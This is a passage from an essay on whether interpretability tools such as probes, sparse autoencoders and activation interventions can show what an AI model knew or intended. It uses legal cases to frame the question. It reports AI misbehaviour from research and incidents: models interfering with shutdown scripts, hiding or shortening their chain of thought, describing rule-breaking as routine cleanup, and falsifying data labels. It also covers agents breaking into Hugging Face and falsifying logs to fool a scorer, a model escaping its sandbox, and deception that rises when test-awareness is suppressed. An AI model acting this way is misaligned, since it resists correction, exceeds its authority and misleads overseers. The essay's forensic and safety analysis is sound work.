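To distinguish knowledge from recklessness, an investigator needs to know how likely the model thought a fact was. The most accessible number is the probability a model assigns to its next word, which measures how likely the model is to write that word. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) asked two models for the outcome of random events. For a coin flip, both gave one answer a probability above 99 per cent. This doesn't show that they thought the coin was almost certain to land that way.

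Other researchers train probes to predict whether a model's answer will be right. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), probes on a forecasting model did this with an AUC of about 0.76 before the model had written any reasoning. The probe's probabilities also have to be calibrated: answers it rates at 80 per cent should be right about 80 per cent of the time. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 0.141 and 0.125 for its two probes, and ranged from 0.130 to 0.629 for measures based on the model's output. A standard correction reduced the probes' gaps to 0.072 and 0.039. Probes are thus competitive with the better output-based measures, but not clearly superior to them.

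A model's written confidence can be misleading. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Yuan et al., 2026) found that written confidence gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct, although a linear probe could predict correctness. An agent's statement that it was "only 60 per cent sure" might therefore be poor evidence of its internal state.

But these probes learn from labels that record whether the answer was correct, not whether the model was sure of it, and a person can be certain and wrong. A probe could also succeed by recognising the kinds of question the model usually gets right, even if the model itself doesn't use this information. And the legal question is how likely the courier thought it was that her case contained drugs, not how likely she was to be right.

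*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the legal question. The researchers gave people and language models a task where they could gather evidence before deciding, and fitted a mathematical model to their choices to estimate how their beliefs changed. The activations of an open reasoning model tracked these estimates. As in the suitcase game, the researchers relied on behaviour to establish what the subject believed, but here they inferred a changing degree of belief instead of assigning one from the number of suitcases.

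### A suitcase game for a language model

In this thought experiment, an agent manages documents for a company. A folder contains ten files, and two, five or all ten of them hold patient records stolen from a hospital. The system has attached one file to an email at random, so the chance that the attached file is stolen is 0.2, 0.5 or 1. The agent can send the email, refuse, or open the file to check. The folder always contains ten files, so the number of items does not vary as it does when people see one suitcase instead of five.

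The prompts' wording needs careful control because models' choices can change when a similar probability appears in words instead of figures (*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, 2025). Half the prompts would give the number of stolen files (10, 5 or 2) and half the number of clean ones (0, 5 or 8), so that a larger number means a higher risk in one half and a lower risk in the other. Other versions would use percentages, ordinary phrases or clues from which the agent has to work out the risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) is a useful example of this approach, as it separately varies the phrasing of probabilities, the layout, the choice of sentences and the tone. The researchers would train the probe on some versions and test it on others.

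The second control concerns payoffs. The agent would earn the same fee for sending any file, but a greater chance of leaking records still means more expected harm. Two versions of the game would separate harm from probability:

| Chance that the file is stolen | Version A: patients per stolen file | Version A: expected patients exposed | Version B: patients per stolen file | Version B: expected patients exposed |
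|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 200 | 40 |

A probe that responded only to expected harm would fail in version A, and one that responded only to the number of patients per file would fail in version B.

The agent would also learn the chance that a security filter will block the email. The filter corresponds to the guards in the human experiment, and the chance of blocking would vary independently of the contents. Each scenario would appear once with the filter first and once with the folder first. The human experiment used different subjects for the two orders, but the same model can be run on both without remembering the other run. The researchers would record the activations just before the agent acts, when it has read everything in either order.

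Many models would presumably refuse to send a file that they were sure was stolen, so the probe might detect an approaching refusal instead of certainty. To check for this, the researchers would make the recipient in some runs the hospital's own investigator. The agent has good reason to send the records to the investigator, but should be just as certain about their contents. The researchers would also compare runs that ended in the same choice.

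Researchers could check their labels by copying each run just before the decision. They would let one copy continue and ask the other, in several ways, how likely the attached file was to be stolen. If the answers did not match the intended probability, they would exclude that scenario. The questions would not affect the decision, and asking them would avoid a complaint made about the research on human participants, that nobody asked them what they believed.

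To show that it separates certainty from risk, the probe would have to distinguish a probability of 1 from one of 0.5 in each new combination of wording, payoff and order, with an AUC of, say, at least 0.9. Averaging across combinations could hide a complete failure in one order, and distinguishing 1 from 0.2 would be too easy. The score should also stay the same when only the filter, the recipient or the amount of harm changes.

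The last requirement is a causal intervention. *Representation Without Control* (2026) shows why a correlation with behaviour is not enough. Its probe tracked whether a gambler's gains and losses were final or only on paper, and higher scores went with bets 84 Swiss francs larger. When the analysis controlled for how the prompts were constructed, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. In the file game, the researchers would change the activations from the pattern for 0.5 to the pattern for 1. The agent should then say that the file is certainly stolen and open it less often to check, since there is nothing left to find out. Its estimate of the risk from the filter should not change.

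Further runs at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 would cover the range the human experiment left out. A steady rise in the score would suggest that the model represents certainty and risk as points on one scale. A sharp jump between 0.95 and 1 in every wording would suggest that the model represents certainty as distinct from risk, although the law can count a person as knowing something without being certain of it.

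## Establishing what a model was trying to do

Suppose the agent in the file game emails a file that it is certain is stolen. It may have wanted to finish its task, to please the person who asked, or to get the records to someone who would expose the theft. It is equally certain in each case, so even a perfect probe for knowledge could not distinguish these aims. Intent depends on which outcome guided the choice, so investigators need evidence of what the agent would have done in other circumstances, as in Ward and colleagues' test. If the recipient already had the records, an agent that only wanted to expose the theft would have no reason to send them, but one that wanted to finish its task would still do so.

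Jurors answer such questions about people by drawing on familiar motives like greed, fear and revenge. Nobody has a comparable list for language models, whose aims come from training that even their developers only partly understand. Researchers have therefore practised on models whose aims they set themselves.

### Looking for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these flaws. The model also exploited the other five, although it had only been trained on documents describing them. This is good evidence of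 an objective, because 47 separate habits would probably not have produced five behaviours that nobody had rewarded. The researchers then trained the model not to reveal the objective when asked.

Four teams that knew nothing about the objective then had three days to look for it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The successful teams' tools included a sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns, called features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. If the same feature is active when a model puts chocolate in a curry and when it reads about flaws in reward models, the two are probably connected.

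The contest cannot show how much interpretability contributed, because every team with access to the model's internals also had the training data. Those data included documents that described the flaws outright, so a team could find the flaws by searching for the right topic. If a model picked up an aim by accident, its training data would not include such documents.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al., 2026) was a larger version, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and did not confess to it. An automated investigator examined the models with different sets of tools. It did best with tools for questioning the model from outside in many different ways, although internal tools sometimes helped. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to expose than models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour, which suggests that the 2025 contest was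 relatively easy.

### Why did models interfere with their own shutdown?

Outside such contests, investigators have to infer a model's aim from its behaviour. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that their machine would shut down before they had finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown script and carried on working. They may have been trying to preserve themselves, or just to finish the problems, unsure which instruction took priority.

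One way to test this is to change the instructions. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Palisade's first account of the experiment, describes increasingly firm versions. An early one asked the model to allow the shutdown even if the model had not completed the task. The firmest added that this instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions reduced the interference, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disobeyed.

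Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda repeated the experiment in 2025 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they report that the model's written reasoning showed a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority over the problems, the model completely stopped interfering with shutdown. Their wording also stopped the interference in two of the OpenAI models that Palisade had tested. Instructions that look equally clear to a person can evidently affect a model differently, so a failure to obey one of them is weak evidence of a competing goal.

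Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models differed greatly, and their behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. They were also less likely to obey it when it appeared in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user. Models are normally trained to give the system prompt more authority, so this result is hard to explain by saying they were simply unsure which instruction took priority, though a desire to survive does not predict it either.

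The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Palisade's researchers accept that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behaviour, and they did not claim to have found a general survival drive. They still want a better account of what motivates models and how training shapes those motivations.

A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* raised a more difficult objection. A model might recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, but not care enough about this to override an explicit instruction. It would then comply once the instruction was clear, just as a model that only wanted to finish the problems would. The reply in the same discussion distinguished two kinds of self-preservation. A model may resist because the shutdown would stop its current task, or because training has taught it to keep itself running whenever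 it can. According to the reply, the first kind is enough to explain the results, though they do not rule out the second.

A different experiment could separate these possibilities. The entries below are predictions, not results.

| Situation | Wants only to finish the task | Weak general drive to keep running | Strong general drive to keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task unfinished, priority unclear | Interferes | Interferes | Interferes |
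| Task unfinished, shutdown clearly has priority | Complies | Complies | Interferes |
| Task finished, no instruction about shutdown | Complies | Interferes | Interferes |

Clarifying the instruction can distinguish the strong drive from the other two explanations, but not those two from each other. The third situation distinguishes a model that is only trying to finish its task from one with either kind of drive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda came close to creating this situation when they removed the task and asked models to shut themselves down, which the models did. But a weak drive might give way to a direct request, so a better test would leave the model free to act without any request.

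The dispute matters more for predicting a model's behaviour than for deciding whether it intended to interfere. On either explanation, the model disables the shutdown script as a means to its goal, so it intends to disable it. But a model whose only goal is to finish its task should be harmless once it has finished, while one whose goal is to keep running may not be.

### Written reasoning as testimony

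Rajamanoharan and Nanda drew their explanation from Gemini's chain of thought, but treated it as a hypothesis to test. How far to trust a chain of thought depends on whether the model needed it to reach its decision and whether the model could have written something else.

A model's written reasoning is most informative when the task is too hard to do without it. OpenAI tested whether its GPT-6 Astra could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside text about something else, and found no sign that it could. But a model can do an easy task without writing out its reasoning. In one example from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, Astra was asked a trivia question and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. Two earlier models tried to follow the same instruction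 but ended up writing about the question. The mug clearly had nothing to do with Astra's answer, but a made-up reason that sounded relevant would be much harder to spot.

OpenAI measures how well models can control their written reasoning by asking them to follow rules about it, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the rule 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Earlier models could hardly have disguised their reasoning if they had tried, which was one reason to trust what they wrote. Greater control removes that reason, although it does not mean that a model uses this control to mislead anyone.

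Monitorability, the extent to which an observer can work out from a model's reasoning what the model did, also fell. Astra often wrote much less reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes almost none. Most of the gap in monitorability disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that its findings are largely based on tests where the company told the model to evade monitoring. That is a fair caution about evasion, but it does not explain the shorter and less informative reasoning, which also appeared in ordinary tests.

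In some of OpenAI's tests, researchers change one detail of a situation, see whether the model's answers change, and ask an observer whether the model's reasoning reveals the detail's influence. When the researchers added a patient's opinion to a set of health questions, Astra's answers shifted, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. Yet its final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. So an investigator can't assume that a model's private reasoning always reveals more about what influenced it than its public answer does.

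Such a test can reveal a pattern across a model's answers but cannot establish what produced a particular one. Suppose a model recommends a drug in 40 per cent of its answers when the patient's opinion is absent and in 60 per cent when it is present. At least a third of the recommendations in the second group (20 out of 60) depended on the opinion. The percentages do not identify which ones, and neither do the written reasons if they look the same in every recommendation.

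A model may also describe its own conduct too favorably. On coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking a rule, Astra tended to present the workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more openly about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate concealment. People also use euphemisms for their own misconduct, such as calling a bribe a facilitation fee, and some of them believe the description is accurate.

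This makes incriminating reasoning stronger evidence of deliberate misconduct than innocent-looking reasoning is of its absence. Suppose a model writes something openly incriminating in 80 per cent of the runs where it deliberately breaks a rule, and in 1 per cent of the runs where it does not. An incriminating passage then multiplies the odds of deliberate misconduct by 80, while innocent-looking reasoning divides them by about five (0.20 / 0.99). If a newer model incriminates itself in only 40 per cent of its deliberate violations, and the 1 per cent rate is unchanged, an incriminating passage still multiplies the odds by 40, but innocent-looking reasoning divides them by only about 1.7. These figures are invented, but OpenAI's results suggest that models are moving in this direction.

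*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year the chain of thought will very probably no longer do what developers now rely on it for. OpenAI expects something similar if future models decline as much as Astra did. Astra uses looped transformers, a design that passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more work before it writes anything. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worry less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because they fear that other companies will take the technique further, until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but has not yet found out what did.

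### Excuses and experiments

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. As in the shutdown dispute, clearer instructions removed most of the behaviour. But in a subset of runs chosen as likely to lead to such attacks, Astra always considered in its reasoning what was in scope, so at least some of the violations were not oversights.

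Astra also often wrote that the environment might be simulated, and it was. The Institute does not yet know whether this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacked only because it thought nobody could be harmed, it was like the courier who thinks the packets are stage props. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions. An investigator should therefore treat "I thought it was a test" as a claim to check, for example by making the environment more realistic and seeing whether the attacks become less common.

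Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran a simpler comparison. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained that inaccurate labels would harm welfare, it falsified none in 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the earlier rate. Astra's behaviour evidently depended on what it thought the labels were for. It may have falsified them to protect models' welfare, or it may not have realised that accuracy was important until it read the explanation. Apollo could distinguish these possibilities by having the prompt describe a harm from inaccurate labels that is unrelated to welfare.

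### What the Hugging Face agents were after

The largest attempt so far to establish a motive from written reasoning was an investigation of a break-in by AI agents. In July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked, not to steal answers.

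The agents' behaviour supports this. Many of them had impossible tasks, and around 1,200 found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Within hours they worked out how to produce the "flag", a piece of data that proves success on a task, without solving the task. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, and most of their joint effort before the attack went into trying to get round this check. Agents that already had the right answer had little reason to steal it, but good reason to find out how the scorer would judge them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so a false belief explains much of what they did.

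The agents' stated reasons are less clear-cut. An AI model tagged the motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When it had to name one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues warn that the two overlap, because an agent could want another agent's records to see how the scorer had treated them. The finding therefore suggests what most of the agents wanted, but any particular agent might have joined for another reason.

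There is better evidence that the agents knew they were outside their authority. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

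These chains of thought are probably more candid than most. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions to deceive the scorer, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. But the agents showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, even though it gave away the whole plan. Perhaps they did not expect the scorer to read it, and one speculated that its thoughts might not be logged. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the agents behaved this way, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought.

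A reader of one investigator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence offered a simpler explanation: the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and communicating or hiding information helped them do that. This fits the agents' interest in the scorer, but it doesn't easily explain why some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. One agent had a very large budget left and still agreed to end its run early. It expected the scorer to reject it and reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero", so it may have thought it had little to lose. Others described their help as altruistic. An OpenAI researcher also pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

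The main weakness of the investigation is that AI did most of the reading. The analysis model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description. The researchers did not have time to check the motive tags in detail, and any errors may well favour the agents.

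The other weakness is that nobody could rerun the main agent. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the attackers, and OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. METR itself has proposed that investigators in such cases ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, according to The Decoder's summary in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Both questions were outside the scope of this investigation. The investigators also had no evidence from inside the model, so they inferred its motive from what the agents did and wrote.

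With access to the model, they could have tested that conclusion directly by giving new agents the scorer's full source code at the start, including a real check on how the flag was obtained, and leaving everything else the same. This would remove the reason to break in for agents that wanted to understand the scorer, but not for agents that wanted worked solutions or access for its own sake.

The closest thing to a rerun of the incident is a test that OpenAI built afterwards. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed a tempting but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4 per cent of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. The conditions of the incident can therefore produce similar behaviour again. But OpenAI varied the model but not the possible rewards, so the test does not show what Sol was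 trying to gain.

### What developers report from inside a model

Anthropic has gone further than these investigators by looking at activations during misconduct. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April, describes several incidents involving earlier versions. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, one version escaped from a restricted environment and then publicised its method. Another, asked to end one job, shut down others as well. Anthropic also found active features that it associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion.

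*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in the card, explains that Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. It then estimated which features mattered to the model's behaviour by using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. In its usual form, the estimate is:

importance of a feature = a × ∂(log-probability of the action) / ∂a

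Researchers can estimate a feature's importance to an action by multiplying how active the feature is by its gradient, which is how quickly the natural log of the action's probability changes with that activity. Suppose "avoiding suspicion" has an activity of 3 and a gradient of 0.2. Its importance is 0.6, which predicts that removing it would multiply the probability of the action by e^−0.6, or about 0.55. A probability of 40 per cent would fall to about 22 per cent. This estimate extrapolates from a tiny change, so researchers have to remove the feature and check the effect before relying on it.

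Evidence like this can support or undermine an explanation based on behaviour and written reasoning. If a model describes an edit as routine while a concealment feature is active, and removing the feature makes it describe the edit openly, the misleading description was probably not accidental. Without the removal test, the feature's label leaves several possibilities open. A feature called "avoiding suspicion" could be active because the model is planning to hide something, because it has noticed that its action looks bad, or because it is reading about someone else who is hiding something. Another feature in the summary is called "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". If it were active during a violation, that would suggest the model recognised the act as wrong, which bears more on what it knew than on what it wanted.

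Investigators also need to know how often such features appear in honest work. The summary lists a feature for hidden back doors in software, and a model would presumably use that feature when helping a company remove a back door. A researcher who looks for sinister features only after something has gone wrong will often find them.

Anthropic's strongest internal evidence about a model's aims comes from changing what the model seems to believe about its situation. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than it had in any earlier generation, a result Anthropic called moderately concerning. Similarly, researchers had earlier found that Claude attempted blackmail once they removed its representations of a scenario as fake. Some of Opus 4.7's good conduct evidently depended on its taking the situation for a test.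 The model may have been trying to look good to its examiners, but the suppression could also have disrupted something else that restrained it. Suppressing an unrelated representation by the same amount would help rule out this second explanation.

In its card for Astra, OpenAI relies mainly on chains of thought for judgements of this kind. Its researchers used another model to judge whether Astra had behaved well because it was thinking about how it would be graded, and they acknowledge that this judgement is "necessarily not causal". They are investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar criticism of a later Anthropic report, arguing that monitoring the chain of thought misses any reasoning the model never writes down. It also says that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models as the model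 they judged, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. METR's investigators had the same problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts that included its own.

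## What would make an interpretability finding credible evidence

With access to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, the investigators could have run tests that no psychiatrist can run on a defendant, but they would have lacked much that a psychiatrist takes for granted.

### A model and a defendant

An investigator who has a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training produces, can make as many copies of the model as she needs, as well as record and alter its activations. She can give one copy the recorded input and another the same input with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a defendant. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the scarcity of recordings from biological neurons as the main obstacle to using the same tools on brains.

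However, running a deployed system again may not reproduce what it did. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists several reasons. Models usually choose their words partly at random. The documents the system looks up may have changed. The provider may have updated the model, or may send requests to different models without telling the user. The random choice of words is the easiest problem to handle, because a full transcript records which words the model chose. An investigator can feed the transcript back in and recompute the activations at each step without new random choices. She needs new runs only to find out what else the model might have done, and then she needs many. If the system emails the stolen file in 30 of 100 runs, neither sending it nor refusing is unusual for it.

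Jurors can usually tell what someone in the courier's position would have realised, because they have spent their lives among people who notice, forget, hope and lie much as they do. The suitcase team relied on the same background to label its scans. Nobody yet has this background knowledge about language models. A model may take an urgent warning as the opening of a novel, or know a fact but fail to connect it with its task, so researchers have to learn from experiments what a model is likely to realise in a given situation.

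A model's developer is usually the only party able to examine it, and can retrain or delete it within days, often for good reasons. The developer may also be liable for what the model did.

### What an expert would have to show

Suppose an expert wants to testify that the document-handling agent knew that the file it emailed was stolen. Her testimony could go wrong in at least eight ways, and there is a condition that guards against each:

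1. She defines the state before she looks for it. If she waits, she can call whatever she finds "knowledge".
2. Her labels come from something other than the tool, such as what the agent had just read. A tool that helps to set its own labels will score well by agreeing with itself.
3. She rules out other explanations for a good score. The suitcase classifier may have detected money.
4. She knows how often the tool is wrong in settings like the disputed one. Several deception probes worked well on simple lies and failed on other kinds.
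5. She changes the activations and the agent's behaviour changes as she predicted. A probe can find information that the agent never uses.
6. Somebody has preserved the weights and logs, so that she is testing the model that acted and not an updated version.
7. Outsiders who do not know which result to expect get the same one. This catches errors, and also choices that happen to favour whoever is paying.
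8. The other side can run tests of its own. Lorne Semrau's lawyer arranged his brain scans without telling the prosecutors, who could not suggest a single question.

The definition needs to be detailed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a tennis player who may be trying to win, to win within a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. Much of her play would look the same in each case. An expert on intent therefore has to write down the rival descriptions of the agent's goal, and an observation that would distinguish them, before seeing the results. An expert who picks a description afterward will probably find one that fits.

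Psychologists faced a similar problem when many of their published findings turned out to be false positives, and some began to register their plans before collecting data. The expert could do the same by filing with the court a plan that specifies the layer she will examine, the threshold for a positive result and the effect she expects from her intervention.

### A dead fish and a random network

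In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found voxels that seemed to respond. The analysis tested each voxel separately but failed to correct for the number of tests. A test with a 5 per cent false positive rate will flag about 500 of 10,000 inactive voxels. One remedy is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0005 per cent for each voxel.

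*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an equivalent experiment on BERT, an older language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive or negative, though the researchers expect that correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations. A probe also had some success predicting the tone of reviews it had not been trained on. One likely reason is that a random network scrambles its input without erasing it. "Terrible" still produces different numbers from "wonderful", so a probe can learn which numbers go with which kind of review even though the network itself has learned nothing.

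The same thing could happen in the file game. A prompt in which all ten files are stolen is worded differently from one in which two of the ten are, so a probe could tell them apart by the wording even if the network doesn't represent what either prompt means. *Rogue AI Agents* raises the same concern about probes that monitor agents, since they may partly be recovering text already in the model's input.

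The expert can check whether her result depends on training by repeating her whole procedure on a copy of the agent with random weights. Suppose her probe has an AUC of 0.93 on the real agent and 0.90 on the random copy. A permutation test would make 0.93 look like very strong evidence, because shuffled labels give about 0.5, but nearly all of that score is available without any training. If the copy scored 0.55, her case would be much stronger. In the salmon paper, this kind of comparison eliminated some false discoveries and greatly reduced the size of other effects. Neuroscientists can shuffle labels, but they have no equivalent of this control because they cannot build a human brain with random connections.

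Sparse autoencoders have the same problem as probes. The paper cites work by Heap and colleagues, who found apparently meaningful features when they applied sparse autoencoders to random networks. An expert who reports that an "avoiding suspicion" feature was active should therefore show that her method does not produce equally convincing features from a random network.

### When several explanations fit

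Suppose that the document agent asks a person to check a file whenever exactly one of two security databases lists it as stolen. Write A for a listing in one database and B for a listing in the other. Here are two explanations of what the agent computes:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both give the same answer for every file, but only the top one includes a step where the agent registers that both databases list the file. A prosecutor might call that step knowledge that the file is stolen. Nobody can choose between the two by watching what the agent does.

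Examining a network's internals may not settle which explanation of its behaviour is correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched small trained networks for circuits, the parts of a network that account for its behaviour. They found many perfect circuits in a single network, and several valid interpretations of each one. Some explanations put the same algorithm in different places, while others described different algorithms. Many passed even strict causal tests, so the explanation was not identifiable, in the statistical sense that the standard of proof did not single one out.

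Larger networks have more redundancy, which can mislead an expert in either direction. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts sometimes compensate. She might remove the agent's "stolen" signal, see no change and conclude that the agent did not know, even though a second pathway was carrying the same information. Or her intervention might activate a pathway that the model does not normally use, so that the change she predicted occurs for the wrong reason.

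*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that researchers still struggle to summarise computations that extend over many generated words. Almost everything an agent does involves such computations. An intervention that works on one model may fail on another or in a different setting. The review describes these as open problems rather than fundamental barriers.

Multiple explanations are a bigger problem for a scientist looking for the one true algorithm than for a court, which needs to know whether the agent's decision depended on the file being stolen. If every explanation that survives testing includes that dependence, it does not matter which is right. If only some do, the expert cannot say that the agent knew. She should report every explanation she could not exclude and run further tests where they differ. In the database example, she could look for activations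 that appear only when both databases list the file, then see whether altering them changes what the agent says about the file.

### A good probe and a rare lie

A company runs a probe on every answer that its model gives. The probe catches 95 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest answers, and one answer in 10,000 is a lie. This is what would happen with a million answers:

| | Lies | Honest answers | Total |
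|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Answers flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 1 per cent, are correct, so an alarm alone is not enough to support an accusation. The probe is still useful because it cuts the number of answers somebody has to check from a million to about 10,000 while catching nearly all the lies.

For 95 per cent of the alarms to be right, the probe could make only five false alarms, or about one in 200,000 honest answers. To be 95 per cent confident of a rate that low, the company would have to test about 600,000 honest answers without a false alarm. No laboratory could run that many trials on volunteers in a scanner. A model could easily produce that many answers, though someone would have to establish that all of them were honest.

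The meaning of an alarm also depends on how the expert chose the answer. If she searched a million answers and brought the court one that the probe had flagged, she started from odds of a lie of about 1 to 10,000. If a customer had complained about that answer and the records already made a lie as likely as not, the same alarm would multiply even odds by 95, making the probability of a lie about 99 per cent. A judge should ask how many answers the expert tested before she found this one.

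The factor of 95 assumes that the probe errs as often in this case as it did in the company's tests. Probes often flag fiction and role-play. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 20 per cent when the model plays a character. An average over mostly ordinary answers would hide that rate, but for an agent told to trade like the crooked Marsh, the factor would be 0.95 / 0.20, or less than 5. Training a model against a detector can also make the detector unreliable, so error rates measured before such training may no longer hold.

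### Preserving the model and letting others test it

Investigators of computer crime already have standards for collecting digital evidence and recording who has handled it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* explains that these standards do not describe in detail the new kinds of evidence that AI systems create. After an incident, a developer would have to keep the weights, the training data, the prompts, any documents the system retrieved, the record of its tool use and its settings at the time. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, would help establish when a behaviour first appeared and whether a particular stage of training encouraged it. The developer could also publish a hash of the weights, which is a short string computed from the file. Altering the file would change its hash, so an expert could confirm years later that she had the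 same weights.

Keeping a dangerous model is risky because someone might steal it or run it carelessly. But a developer can encrypt the model and still preserve it, if somebody keeps the key and investigators have a way to request access.

Blind replication matters even when everyone is honest. The salmon paper cites a 2020 study in which different research groups analysed the same brain-imaging data to answer the same question and got different results. For the document agent, a court could give two outside teams the weights and a set of transcripts. In some transcripts the agent had read that the file was stolen, and in others it had read something equally alarming about a different file. The teams would have to sort the transcripts without being told which were which. The 2025 contest to find a hidden objective used a similar arrangement. If both teams sorted the transcripts correctly,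 their results would be much harder to dismiss than a developer's account of its own model.

The opposing side needs access to the model because an expert makes many choices, such as which layer to probe and which experiments to report. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), the makers of many of the most capable forensic tools are reluctant to reveal how the tools work. A developer will be even more reluctant to give its model's weights to an opponent. As a compromise, the developer could run the opponent's tests on its own machines while a neutral expert watches, and both sides would get the results. If it refused even that, the judge would have good reason to exclude the developer's own tests.

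Little is known about how well any of these tools would serve as evidence. *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, points out that researchers have not yet evaluated the forensic value of methods for explaining AI systems. No well-known ruling addresses whether a court should admit a probe score or a similar reading of a model's activations, though an obscure one may exist.

### Proposed Rule 707

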